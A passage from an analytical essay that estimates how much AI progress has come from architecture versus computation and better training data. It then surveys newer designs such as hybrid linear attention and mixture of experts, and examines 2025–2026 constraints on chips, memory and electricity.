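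The transformer's steeper curve is therefore probably real, at least compared with an old-fashioned LSTM's, but its value at commercial scale is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Public benchmark results can't yet narrow that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to measure algorithmic progress directly from them, but had too few starting models at different compute budgets to test whether scale mattered.

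### Better networks or better text?

Experiments that start with an LSTM include the period's biggest architectural change, the switch to transformers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* starts after that switch, with GPT-2. It uses one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. It trains models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scores them on ten sets of fairly easy questions because a model's prediction error isn't comparable between different texts.

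At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better text raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The recipes include more than architecture, so architecture's own share is smaller still. The combined gain was also less than the product of the two, which is 44. From the oldest recipe and text to the newest, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

This supports Beren's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after subtracting computation. Ho's estimate has this weakness because it can't distinguish better use of the same text from better text. In the decomposition of progress from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, better use of data accounts for 16.8% of the gain and better use of parameters for only 2.1%. But Epoch AI warns that small changes to the fitting procedure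 sometimes reverse that result.

The balance could be different at commercial scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from text of mixed quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at small compute budgets but eventually does harm as they grow. Many changes to the network are meant to keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These changes make more computation usable, but tests on small models show almost none of this benefit because those models would have trained well anyway.

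### What computation bought from 2022 to 2025

For larger and more recent models, the most direct evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They gathered data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

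The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)). This transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where progress is harder to see. The period term measures improvements that all developers share, the developer term measures what a company does better than others, and the remainder covers everything particular to one model.

The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the computation would raise a model's score from 50% (log-odds of 0) to about 69% (log-odds of 0.79). Another tenfold increase would raise it to 83%. The standard error is 0.19, so the score after the first increase could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 76%.

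The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last thirds of the data. Dividing by 0.79 converts this to 0.88 orders of magnitude of computation, so shared methods were worth about 7.5 times more computation. Meanwhile, computation at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The paper attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to computation.

Those percentages measure each model's whole performance, not the improvement between the two models. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a tiny model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. From one model to the other, computation added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared methods added 0.7 and the developer's advantage added 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. Computation made up about three quarters of the positive contributions.

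That negative remainder is suspicious, and could mean that GPT-4.5's training used computation inefficiently or that it used less than the paper assumes. The paper relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is three times one analyst's estimate for the largest training runs behind the models of 2026, a year after GPT-4.5. If the true figure were a tenth of the paper's, computation would have grown 500-fold and added 2.1 instead of 2.9.

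Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that had estimated inputs. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOPs, so computation at the frontier grew only about 80-fold. Even this seems too high, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule (six times parameters times training tokens) gives 10^25.8 FLOPs if N includes all the parameters, but 10^24.5 if N includes only the active ones, as it should.

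With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, but it scored 73.2%, compared with 30.2% for Llama. The paper's coefficient implies that the extra computation would explain about a quarter of that difference in log-odds. This is only one pair of models, and correcting the data would also change the coefficient. Still, the mistake treats a saving from a change in architecture as an effect of computing power.

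The estimate for shared methods also varies widely depending on which models are included. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in computation adds only 0.47 and the period term is 0.80, so the same calculation equates shared methods with about 50 times more computation instead of 7.5. Among major developers' models of all sizes, the estimate is about 2 times.

Below the frontier, methods clearly mattered more. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. The real saving was smaller, because the model at the end of the comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger model, and its computation figure appears to cover only the retraining afterwards. Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest advantages of any developers, each equivalent to about 60 times more computation than small developers. Microsoft's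 advantage probably has more to do with data than with architecture, since its Phi models are known for their synthetic training text.

### Why the estimates differ

These studies use different starting models, scales and tests. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of three of them, so the disagreement isn't really between rival groups of researchers.

| Study | Starting point | Largest computation | Test | Gain from methods |
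|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Models of 2014 | Published models up to 2023 | Predicting text | 22,000× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | An LSTM | About 10¹⁷ FLOPs, extended to 1.3 × 10²² | Predicting text | 3,360× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | GPT-2 and its training text | 10¹⁹ | Easy questions | 3.7× from recipes, 12× from text |
| Mertens and colleagues | Models of 2022 and 2023 | About 4 × 10²⁷, by an outside estimate | Harder exam questions | 7.5× from shared methods |

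The two largest numbers include the switch to transformers and the two smallest start after it, which by itself explains much of the conflict between them. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the benefit of extra computation between 2022 and 2025. That fits Gundlach's finding that later refinements hardly changed the transformer's slope, although their test was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change.

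Architecture's share of the progress also depends on the unit of measurement. Ho and Mertens both use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been introduced. Suppose a transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs replaces an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵. By the power laws above, the loss falls by 2.73. Switching to the transformer lowers the loss by 0.45 if it happens before the increase in compute, and by 0.62 if it happens after. On average, architecture accounts for about 20% of the total reduction in loss.

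Measured in computation, the same architecture is equivalent to a 540-fold increase, compared with a 100,000-fold increase from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, the architecture accounts for about 35% of the combined gain. The two networks themselves have not changed, so Ho's finding that computation explains 60 to 95% of the gains is compatible with a very valuable change of architecture.

The March 2025 cutoff also favours computation. Mertens and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, and the last frontier model in their data is GPT-4.5. When they added ten reasoning models, computation remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times more training computation. That gain came from training and longer answers, so it reduces pretraining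 computation's share without adding much to architecture's.

### The share that belongs to architecture

Between 2014 and 2023, growth in physical computation and Ho's estimate of the gains from better methods add up to about 10.3 orders of magnitude. If the transformer contributed a constant factor of 7.2, as Ho estimates, it accounts for 8% of this total. If it contributed a factor of 352, and mixture of experts and the smaller improvements contributed another factor of 2.6, architecture accounts for almost 30%. The higher figure depends on the long extrapolation from tiny LSTMs.

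For 2019 to 2025, the 3.7-fold gain from recipes can serve as an estimate of architecture's contribution, although it includes other things. The computation used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold in six years. Combined with the measured 15-fold gain from recipes and text together, that makes about 4.9 orders of magnitude, of which recipes contributed at most 12%. The newest recipe in that experiment did not use a mixture of experts. If such a design adds a further factor of 7, architecture's share rises to about a quarter.

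Architecture probably accounts for 10% to 30% of past progress, mostly through the transformer and perhaps mixture of experts. Computing power accounts for more than half. Better text and training methods account for much of the rest, including a large part of what people call algorithmic progress.

Architecture can still be a good investment even though it accounts for a small share of past progress. Companies increased computation a million-fold by spending vastly more on it, while a small group of researchers designed the transformer, though finding such a design also takes computation for experiments. The gains from computing power also depended on the architecture. By the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOPs would only match a transformer trained with 1/650 as much computation, and few companies would have paid for the larger machine to get that result.

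## What can a new architecture do that more hardware cannot?

In principle, more hardware can make up for a worse architecture. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models suggest that an LSTM could match one of the largest transformers of 2026, but only with roughly 300,000 times as much computation, which is more than anyone could buy. So architecture matters even if it only changes how much computation a result takes. Some researchers argue that a transformer can't do certain tasks at any size, in which case no amount of hardware would be enough.

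### Removing obstacles to scaling

In August 2026, Beren argued that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a model from improving as it grows, and that people misunderstand it as a search for tweaks that slightly lower the loss at a fixed size. Scaling laws hold only when nothing else limits the model. Bad data, a poor optimiser or the network itself can flatten the scaling curve. These obstacles usually start as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale.

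Query-key normalisation is an architectural change that helps keep the training of large models stable. Attention scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the new token's query, both of which are lists of numbers. To focus sharply on one token, a model has to make its queries and keys larger, and in a big network the scores can grow until low-precision arithmetic fails and training becomes unstable. Normalisation prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys. In a small model, it hardly affects the loss.

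### From LSTMs to attention

An LSTM keeps everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, which it updates one token at a time. During training, the error signal travels back through all of these updates, and each one multiplies it. If every update multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 updates, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. LSTMs have gates that reduce this problem but do not remove it. Faster chips would not help the model learn connections between distant words if the error signal never reaches the earlier word.

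Attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a new token can read any of them directly and the error signal can return in one step. Residual connections solve a similar problem across layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing what came before. Part of the error signal then passes through every layer unchanged, so developers can stack far more layers than before.

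The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and ten times as much memory for the stored keys and values.

### A smaller KV cache

In the original transformer, every query head had its own keys and values, which made the KV cache very large. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set. Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, stores a single compressed vector for each token and recovers every head's keys and values from it.

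In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each key and value, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes instead of 336. The eight-chip H100 server described earlier can hold 11 such conversations. Without sharing, it could hold only one, and holding all 11 would take the combined memory of six servers.

More hardware could therefore have achieved the same result, but at six times the cost. The saving is also only a constant factor, since the cache still grows with every token. Sharing keys and values limits how much the information stored for each head can differ, and latent attention needs some extra arithmetic. Still, Beren credits these designs with extending practical context lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands.

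### Storing more than the model computes

A dense network uses all its parameters for every token, so it can't store more without also computing more. A mixture of experts avoids this by dividing part of each layer into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, including those in 16 of its 896 experts. It does about 0.2 trillion operations per token, 27 times fewer than the 5.6 trillion that a dense model of the same size would do, although the dense model would presumably be better.

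The memory and network demands described earlier remain. The router can also fail, for instance by sending most tokens to a few experts while the others learn little. Kimi (2026) describes routing and optimisation as first-order challenges at this sparsity and recommends running the model on at least 64 closely linked chips.

### Reading only part of a long text

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only some of it. An indexer, a small form of attention that needs little compute, scores all the earlier tokens, and full attention then reads only those with the highest scores. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot adopted this method in November 2026. In the updated model, K3.1 Pro, 24 of the 93 layers use an indexer that selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one.

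Suppose scoring a token with the indexer takes one-twentieth (an invented figure) of the compute needed to read it with full attention. With n earlier tokens, a new token then takes as much compute as n/20 + 2,048 full-attention reads, instead of n.

| Earlier tokens | Cost with full attention | Cost with an indexer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,548 | 3.9× |
| 1 million | 1 million | 52,048 | 19× |
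| 100 million | 100 million | 5 million | 20× |

The saving cannot exceed 20-fold, because the indexer still processes every earlier token. When generating text, the model could handle a context up to 20 times as long with the same computation per token. But the total attention computation for reading a text grows with the square of its length, so the same total would cover a text only about 4.5 times as long. Beren expects sparse attention to make contexts of more than 10 million tokens practical, but knows of no method that removes the quadratic growth without some other loss.

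### Repairing the residual stream

With residual connections, every layer adds its output to the same running total. The total grows with depth, so each later layer has less influence on it. It is also the only channel between layers, and may become too narrow for all the information a large model has to carry. Hyperconnections address this by keeping several running totals and learning how to mix them. With attention residuals, each layer instead takes a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, much as attention does with earlier tokens.

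Both repairs should matter most in very large networks, but *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot's Kimi team, found a modest gain in small ones too. At about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a network with the new design matched a standard one trained with 1.25 times as much computation. The change added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to response time.

Hardware limits shaped even this design. Letting every layer read every earlier output would mean sending all those outputs between chips, so the team combined them into about eight blocks. The team expects better links between chips to make the full version practical, though in its largest test the two versions had almost the same loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), whose model uses the block version, calculates that a naive implementation of the full version would also triple the memory needed for saved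 intermediate results.

### Do any rivals beat the transformer?

The transformer's main rivals, state-space models and linear attention, store a fixed-size table of numbers in each layer and update it with every token, as an LSTM does. Unlike an LSTM, they use only updates that a chip can combine in groups, so the chip can process many tokens at once during training. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory that one layer needs for a text of about 32,000 tokens.

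| Type of layer | Memory for one layer |
|---|---|
| Attention with 32 sets of keys and values | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention with 8 sets | 128 MiB |
| The same, reading only the last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | 1.05 MiB |

With a million tokens, the first two figures would be about 30 times larger and the last would stay the same. But a fixed-size table can't hold every detail of an ever longer text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models with different mixtures of linear and full attention. The mixture made little difference to general language prediction, but models with more full attention were much better at recalling details. The paper recommends one layer of full attention for every three to six linear layers.

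Most serious rivals are therefore hybrids. If one layer in four uses full attention, the cache shrinks by almost 75%, because the other layers store so little. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of up to 75% for a 48-billion-parameter hybrid. Trained with the same recipe as a full-attention version, the hybrid did better on every task tested and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that hybrids reached a lower loss than full attention for the same amount of computation, and that seven linear layers for each full one worked well at large compute budgets. Kimi K3 later used linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers.

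Olmo Hybrid is the largest of these controlled comparisons, at about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Merrill and colleagues took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. It was worse at programming after pretraining, but was ahead in every main area after further training on selected text. That later stage used a different batch size and a slightly different data mixture, so the pretraining results are cleaner evidence.

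Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Many early comparisons gave the looped model more computation than the ordinary transformer, which *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) rightly calls unfair. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) summarises comparisons at equal computation, in which looped models have a higher loss and do worse on factual knowledge but match or beat ordinary transformers on reasoning. This makes sense if knowledge depends mainly on the number of parameters and reasoning on the number of steps.

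Looping looks better when text is scarce. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Looped models needed 2.2 times less computation to match the best result of a carefully tuned standard transformer, probably because they have fewer parameters and are therefore less able to memorise their training text.

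### A constant saving or a steeper curve?

A hybrid architecture that needs 35% less computation helps a developer about as much as having 1.5 times as many chips, so more hardware can replace that saving. A better scaling exponent is harder to replace with hardware because the saving grows with every increase in computation, as it did when transformers replaced LSTMs.

Merrill and colleagues looked for such a change by training transformers and hybrids with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, but found no statistically clear difference in the exponents. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant B in the data penalty B/D^0.22 was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. By this formula, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to reach the same penalty. The team also projects that the hybrid's saving in text grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters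 to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but the projection comes from a fit with free exponents, which is very uncertain. At 10²² FLOPs, the 95% interval for the difference in loss includes zero.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes a theory of why the exponents are the same. The penalties for limited text and limited parameters are each inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount available. A well-balanced budget increases both text and parameters with the square root of computation, C, so the avoidable loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times the computation. Architecture changes only the constants in this theory, but a design that cuts the avoidable loss by 10% would still have the same effect as 1.9 times as much computation at every scale.

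Liu and Gore's formula fits three families of models well, but all three are fairly conventional transformers, so the fits are weak evidence about other designs. Liu and Gore think that the layers of today's models mostly do similar work and average out each other's errors, which makes one part of the loss inversely proportional to depth. Under their theory, that part could be inversely proportional to the cube of depth if each layer instead carried out a small step of one smooth calculation.

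Chen and colleagues report an exception that involves depth. They start training with a shallower network and add layers partway through, so that the model gains most of its depth when it is ready to learn more complicated patterns. They also tested a simpler change, a "boundary operator" that rescales the residual stream between groups of layers and adds back the output of the early layers. Both changes improved the exponent, but looping alone did not.

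| Study | Change | Computation | Advantage over the standard design | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Three quarters of attention layers replaced | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs | 1.5× | No clear change |
| *Attention Residuals* | Layers choose among earlier outputs | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.25× | 0.058 instead of 0.057 |
| Chen and colleagues | Depth added during training | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8× | Better |
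| Chen and colleagues | Boundary operator | 10²⁰ | 1.25× | Slightly better |

The growing network's advantage rose from 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10²¹, and the team projects 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. The advantage therefore grows only about 1.1-fold for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 2.4-fold for transformers over LSTMs. If the trend held up to the largest runs of 2026, the advantage would be a little over 3-fold. The 7.4-billion-parameter version matched GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model with about one-twentieth of the computation, but most of that gain must come from other improvements since 2020, because the advantage over a current transformer was only 1.8-fold. Adding layers during training is also partly a training method, while the boundary operator is more clearly architecture but has a smaller effect.

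On this evidence, the new designs of 2025 and 2026 improve a model about as much as 1.5 to 2 times the computation would. Kimi reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from K2 to K3, but that figure includes the effect of better data and training recipes. None of these designs comes close to the gain that the transformer brought.

### Are some tasks out of reach at any size?

A transformer applies the same number of layers to each token, however hard or long the question is. This puts a formal limit on state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step. In a shell game, for example, the player has to track which of five cups hides a ball while someone swaps the cups many times.

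In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that covers what circuits can do when their depth stays fixed as the input grows. The shell game is among the hardest problems in NC¹, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the two classes differ, as most computer scientists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can follow a shell game of unlimited length, however wide its layers are.

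Linear attention can track swaps if its updates can perform them. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its table by a matrix at each token. In the form that Merrill and colleagues use, this can swap a stored pair, turning (a, b) into (b, a). The original form can only average the two, which loses their order. On short programs that swap five variables, the swapping form was almost perfect at every length tested. The original form scored 21% after 64 swaps, about the same as guessing, and the transformer's accuracy also fell quickly.

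The results reversed when the models had to look up one bit in a long list. Transformers were nearly perfect, while the pure DeltaNet's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%. A hybrid could do both tasks. It could also track which entry of a list a variable pointed to and then look up that entry. Under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, Merrill and colleagues prove that neither type of layer alone can do this combined task for all input lengths.

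This is the best formal case for a new architecture, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps need only about 20 such rounds, which a network with enough layers could do in a single pass. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out handling any particular length with more hardware. In the experiments, however, small transformers did not learn such a method from ordinary training.

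The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to answer in one pass. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each token becomes input for the next, and the number of steps grows with the length of the answer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers with enough written steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Reasoning models work this way, so they can eventually solve problems that they can't solve in a single pass.

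Writing out the steps is slow, though. At 80 tokens a second, a million one-token steps take about three and a half hours, while a DeltaNet layer could follow the swaps as it reads. Faster memory would shorten the wait, and a hybrid could avoid it. For tasks like this, a better architecture saves time and money but doesn't add a new capability.

### Learning after training, and from few examples

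The best-known critics of scaling worry more about learning. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever said that today's models generalise far worse than people do, and that progress would again depend more on research than on scale. He imagined a powerful AI that would quickly learn jobs after deployment. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace language models with systems that learn to predict how the world behaves and plan with those predictions. Both have pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in ten or twenty hours.

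A teenager has heard or read something like 100 million words, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Hardware alone does little to close this gap. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, unlimited computation had only about the same effect as five times as much text. But nobody has shown that the transformer causes the gap. The training method could be responsible, and people also learn from sight and touch and start with whatever evolution built into the brain.

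Models can learn from a few examples in a prompt without changing their parameters, because attention lets them refer back to the examples. What they learn is lost when the conversation ends. The transformer architecture allows developers to keep updating the parameters after release, but doing so separately for each user would be expensive, because the hardware could no longer read one set of parameters from memory to serve many users at once. Adding a small set of parameters for each user to a shared model would cost much less, but it is unclear how much a model could learn this way.

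LeCun has also argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail at long tasks. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, fewer than one in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be right.

Results from 2026 contradict this prediction. Kimi K3 designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run without human help, checking it in simulation, and Anthropic's model produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The formula fails because it applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake, and these models could test and correct their work. The results are a weaker answer to Sutskever's objection. They show that a model can become very capable without learning as efficiently as a person, at least where it has plenty of text or can practise against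 a reliable check. In fields with little text and few reliable checks, inefficient learning could still hold models back.

### The hardware lottery

The comparisons so far have assumed today's chips, but those chips have helped determine which architectures look good. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

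Deep neural networks such as AlexNet are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices. Progress had to wait for graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

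The transformer was also lucky to suit the available hardware, because its training keeps a GPU busy and an LSTM's does not. Designers of newer recurrent models learned from this and chose updates that a GPU can compute in parallel. Other ideas suit the hardware less well. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

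A different chip could favour different designs. On a GPU, memory bandwidth is the scarcest resource, followed by arithmetic and then memory capacity. Beren notes that this order is reversed on chips such as those of Groq and Cerebras, which keep data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor. A mixture of experts uses more memory capacity to reduce arithmetic, which is a good tradeoff on a GPU but a poor one on an SRAM chip. A looped model, which reuses a small set of parameters many times, should suit SRAM much better.

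The lottery is hard to escape because chips are slow and expensive to develop. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models they expect to last. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, sees a benefit in this because it concentrates effort on methods that work now, but warns that specialised AI chips may narrow the choice of methods too early. When a new architecture loses to the transformer on a GPU, the result depends partly on how well the GPU suits each design. Nobody knows how many good designs have lost for this reason, because a fair test might require a chip that does not exist.

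## How far can chips, memory and training data keep growing?

The leading companies have gained more each year by acquiring hardware than they would from any of the recent designs. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Whether hardware can keep growing this fast depends on what drove the increase.

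### Better chips, more chips or a larger share

A company's computing power can grow because chips give more computation for the money, because the world spends more on them, or because the company gets a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's fourfold growth includes a 1.33-fold gain in share. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The remaining growth, a factor of 4 / (1.33 × 1.3), or about 2.3, must come from higher world spending.

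| Source of OpenAI's growth | Factor per year | Share of growth on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More computation for the money | 1.3 | 19% |
| More spending worldwide | 2.3 | 60% |
| A larger share for OpenAI | 1.33 | 21% |

These figures are rough. The largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing power, the total grew 2.2-fold rather than threefold. On either estimate, better chips account for little of the growth, and OpenAI's data centres show the same pattern. Their electricity supply grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years, while their computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, so computation per watt improved only 1.8-fold, or about 34% a year.

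A tenfold increase takes almost nine years at 30% growth a year, but 20 months if growth is fourfold a year. If spending stopped rising, growth would fall only gradually towards 30%, because each year's chips add to those already running. When the world's stock has just tripled in a year, two thirds of it was bought in that year. The same spending would multiply the stock by about 1.9 in the next year, 1.6 in the year after that and 1.5 in the third, if no old chips were retired. Even the 30% may depend on rising sales, since chip companies pay for research out of their revenue.

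### Why the leading companies have to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Including xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta, the share was probably still below half. The rest are used to run smaller developers' models, recommend videos and adverts, and do many other tasks.

This lets the leaders grow faster than the industry, but not for long. Epoch AI considers two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world total.

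To keep quadrupling after that, they would need global spending to roughly triple every year, even with chips improving by 30% a year. Epoch AI suggests $1 trillion as a possible level for 2027, which is almost 1% of world output. Two more years of tripling would bring spending to about $9 trillion, which the world could afford only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

A forecaster who broke down the growth of the largest training runs in 2025 also found that it depends on temporary gains. In this breakdown, chips of a given area improve 1.35-fold a year, production of AI chips grows 1.65-fold, and the share of them used in a single run grows 1.5-fold, which multiply to about 3.3-fold. Once the share stops growing and manufacturers can make more chips only by building new factories, the forecaster expects about 1.2-fold a year from better chips and 1.3-fold from production. Training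 runs would then grow about 1.56-fold a year and take about five years to grow tenfold.

### Users compete for the same chips

Training also has to share chips with the running of finished models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) starts its estimate of supply with the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, at 35 or more tokens a second for each user.

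The calculation assumes that a rack processes one user's prompt while generating another's answer, so only the slower of arithmetic and memory access limits speed. Epoch AI then corrected the result using 111 measured runs. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with the 25,000-token prompts typical of coding agents, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

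Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and by one estimate the total for all providers has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

That range is too wide to predict when a shortage would begin. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and every prompt has 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply in under five months starting from the high figure, or in about three years starting from the low one. With 128,000-token prompts, the high figure is already eight times the supply. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the counted tokens come from small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the best closed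 models. The rise of about 30% in hourly GPU rental prices in the first months of 2026 is firmer evidence that chips were scarce.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In late 2026, the best-documented shortage was in memory. HBM is made from DRAM, which is also the working memory in phones and PCs, so AI companies compete with phone and PC makers for it. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that manufacturers had already settled much of their 2027 allocation. *Three Memory Makers' 2027 Capacity Already Sold Out* (Bao) reported that buyers typically got only 60 to 70% of what they wanted, and that one industry executive expected HBM and AI servers to take about 70% of DRAM capacity.

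SK hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker and a supplier to Nvidia, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company said on its October earnings call that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (Dong, 2026, *Demand Is Twice Supply*). But "sold out" includes orders still under negotiation, and signed contracts cover only a little over half of its output for 2027 and 2028.

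The company expects the volume of DRAM that buyers can obtain across the whole market to grow by about 25% in 2027, far less than the threefold growth in computing power. AI companies can take memory from phones and PCs, but if they already use 70% of capacity, taking all the rest would give them only 1.4 times as much. After that, either memory production has to grow faster or there will be less memory for each unit of computing power.

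SK hynix says some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are already planning to stretch their supply of memory chips by using stacks of 8 instead of 12. The same number of chips then makes 50% more stacks, enough for more processors. Each stack would hold only slightly less than today, because eight of the next generation's 4-gigabyte chips hold 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for twelve of today's 3-gigabyte chips. But a stack of twelve new chips would hold 48 gigabytes, so the smaller stacks leave less room for larger models and longer conversations.

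A memory maker has an interest in predicting shortages, and investors are less sure. Ganglani notes that SK hynix shares had fallen by just over half from their peak in mid-2026 because of fears that AI spending would slow. The company itself is hedging, as it will build the shells of new factories early but install equipment only as demand requires (Kwon and Park, 2026, *SK hynix: DRAM and HBM Sold Out Until 2029*).

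There is less public evidence about packaging, the step that joins processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. One forecaster estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5 to 10% of the most advanced chipmaking capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors. If so, packaging and memory limited the supply of finished AI chips more than processor production did.

Electricity looks like less of a constraint than memory in SK hynix's forecast for 2027. It expects cloud companies to more than double the power they have secured and to increase capital spending by over 60%. Twice the power, with a third more computation per watt, would allow about 2.7 times as much computation, while the extra spending, with 30% more computation per dollar, would pay for only 2.1 times as much. But companies can't use the power until they have data centres to connect to it, and Ganglani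 reports that construction is still a bottleneck.

### The largest training runs up to 2031

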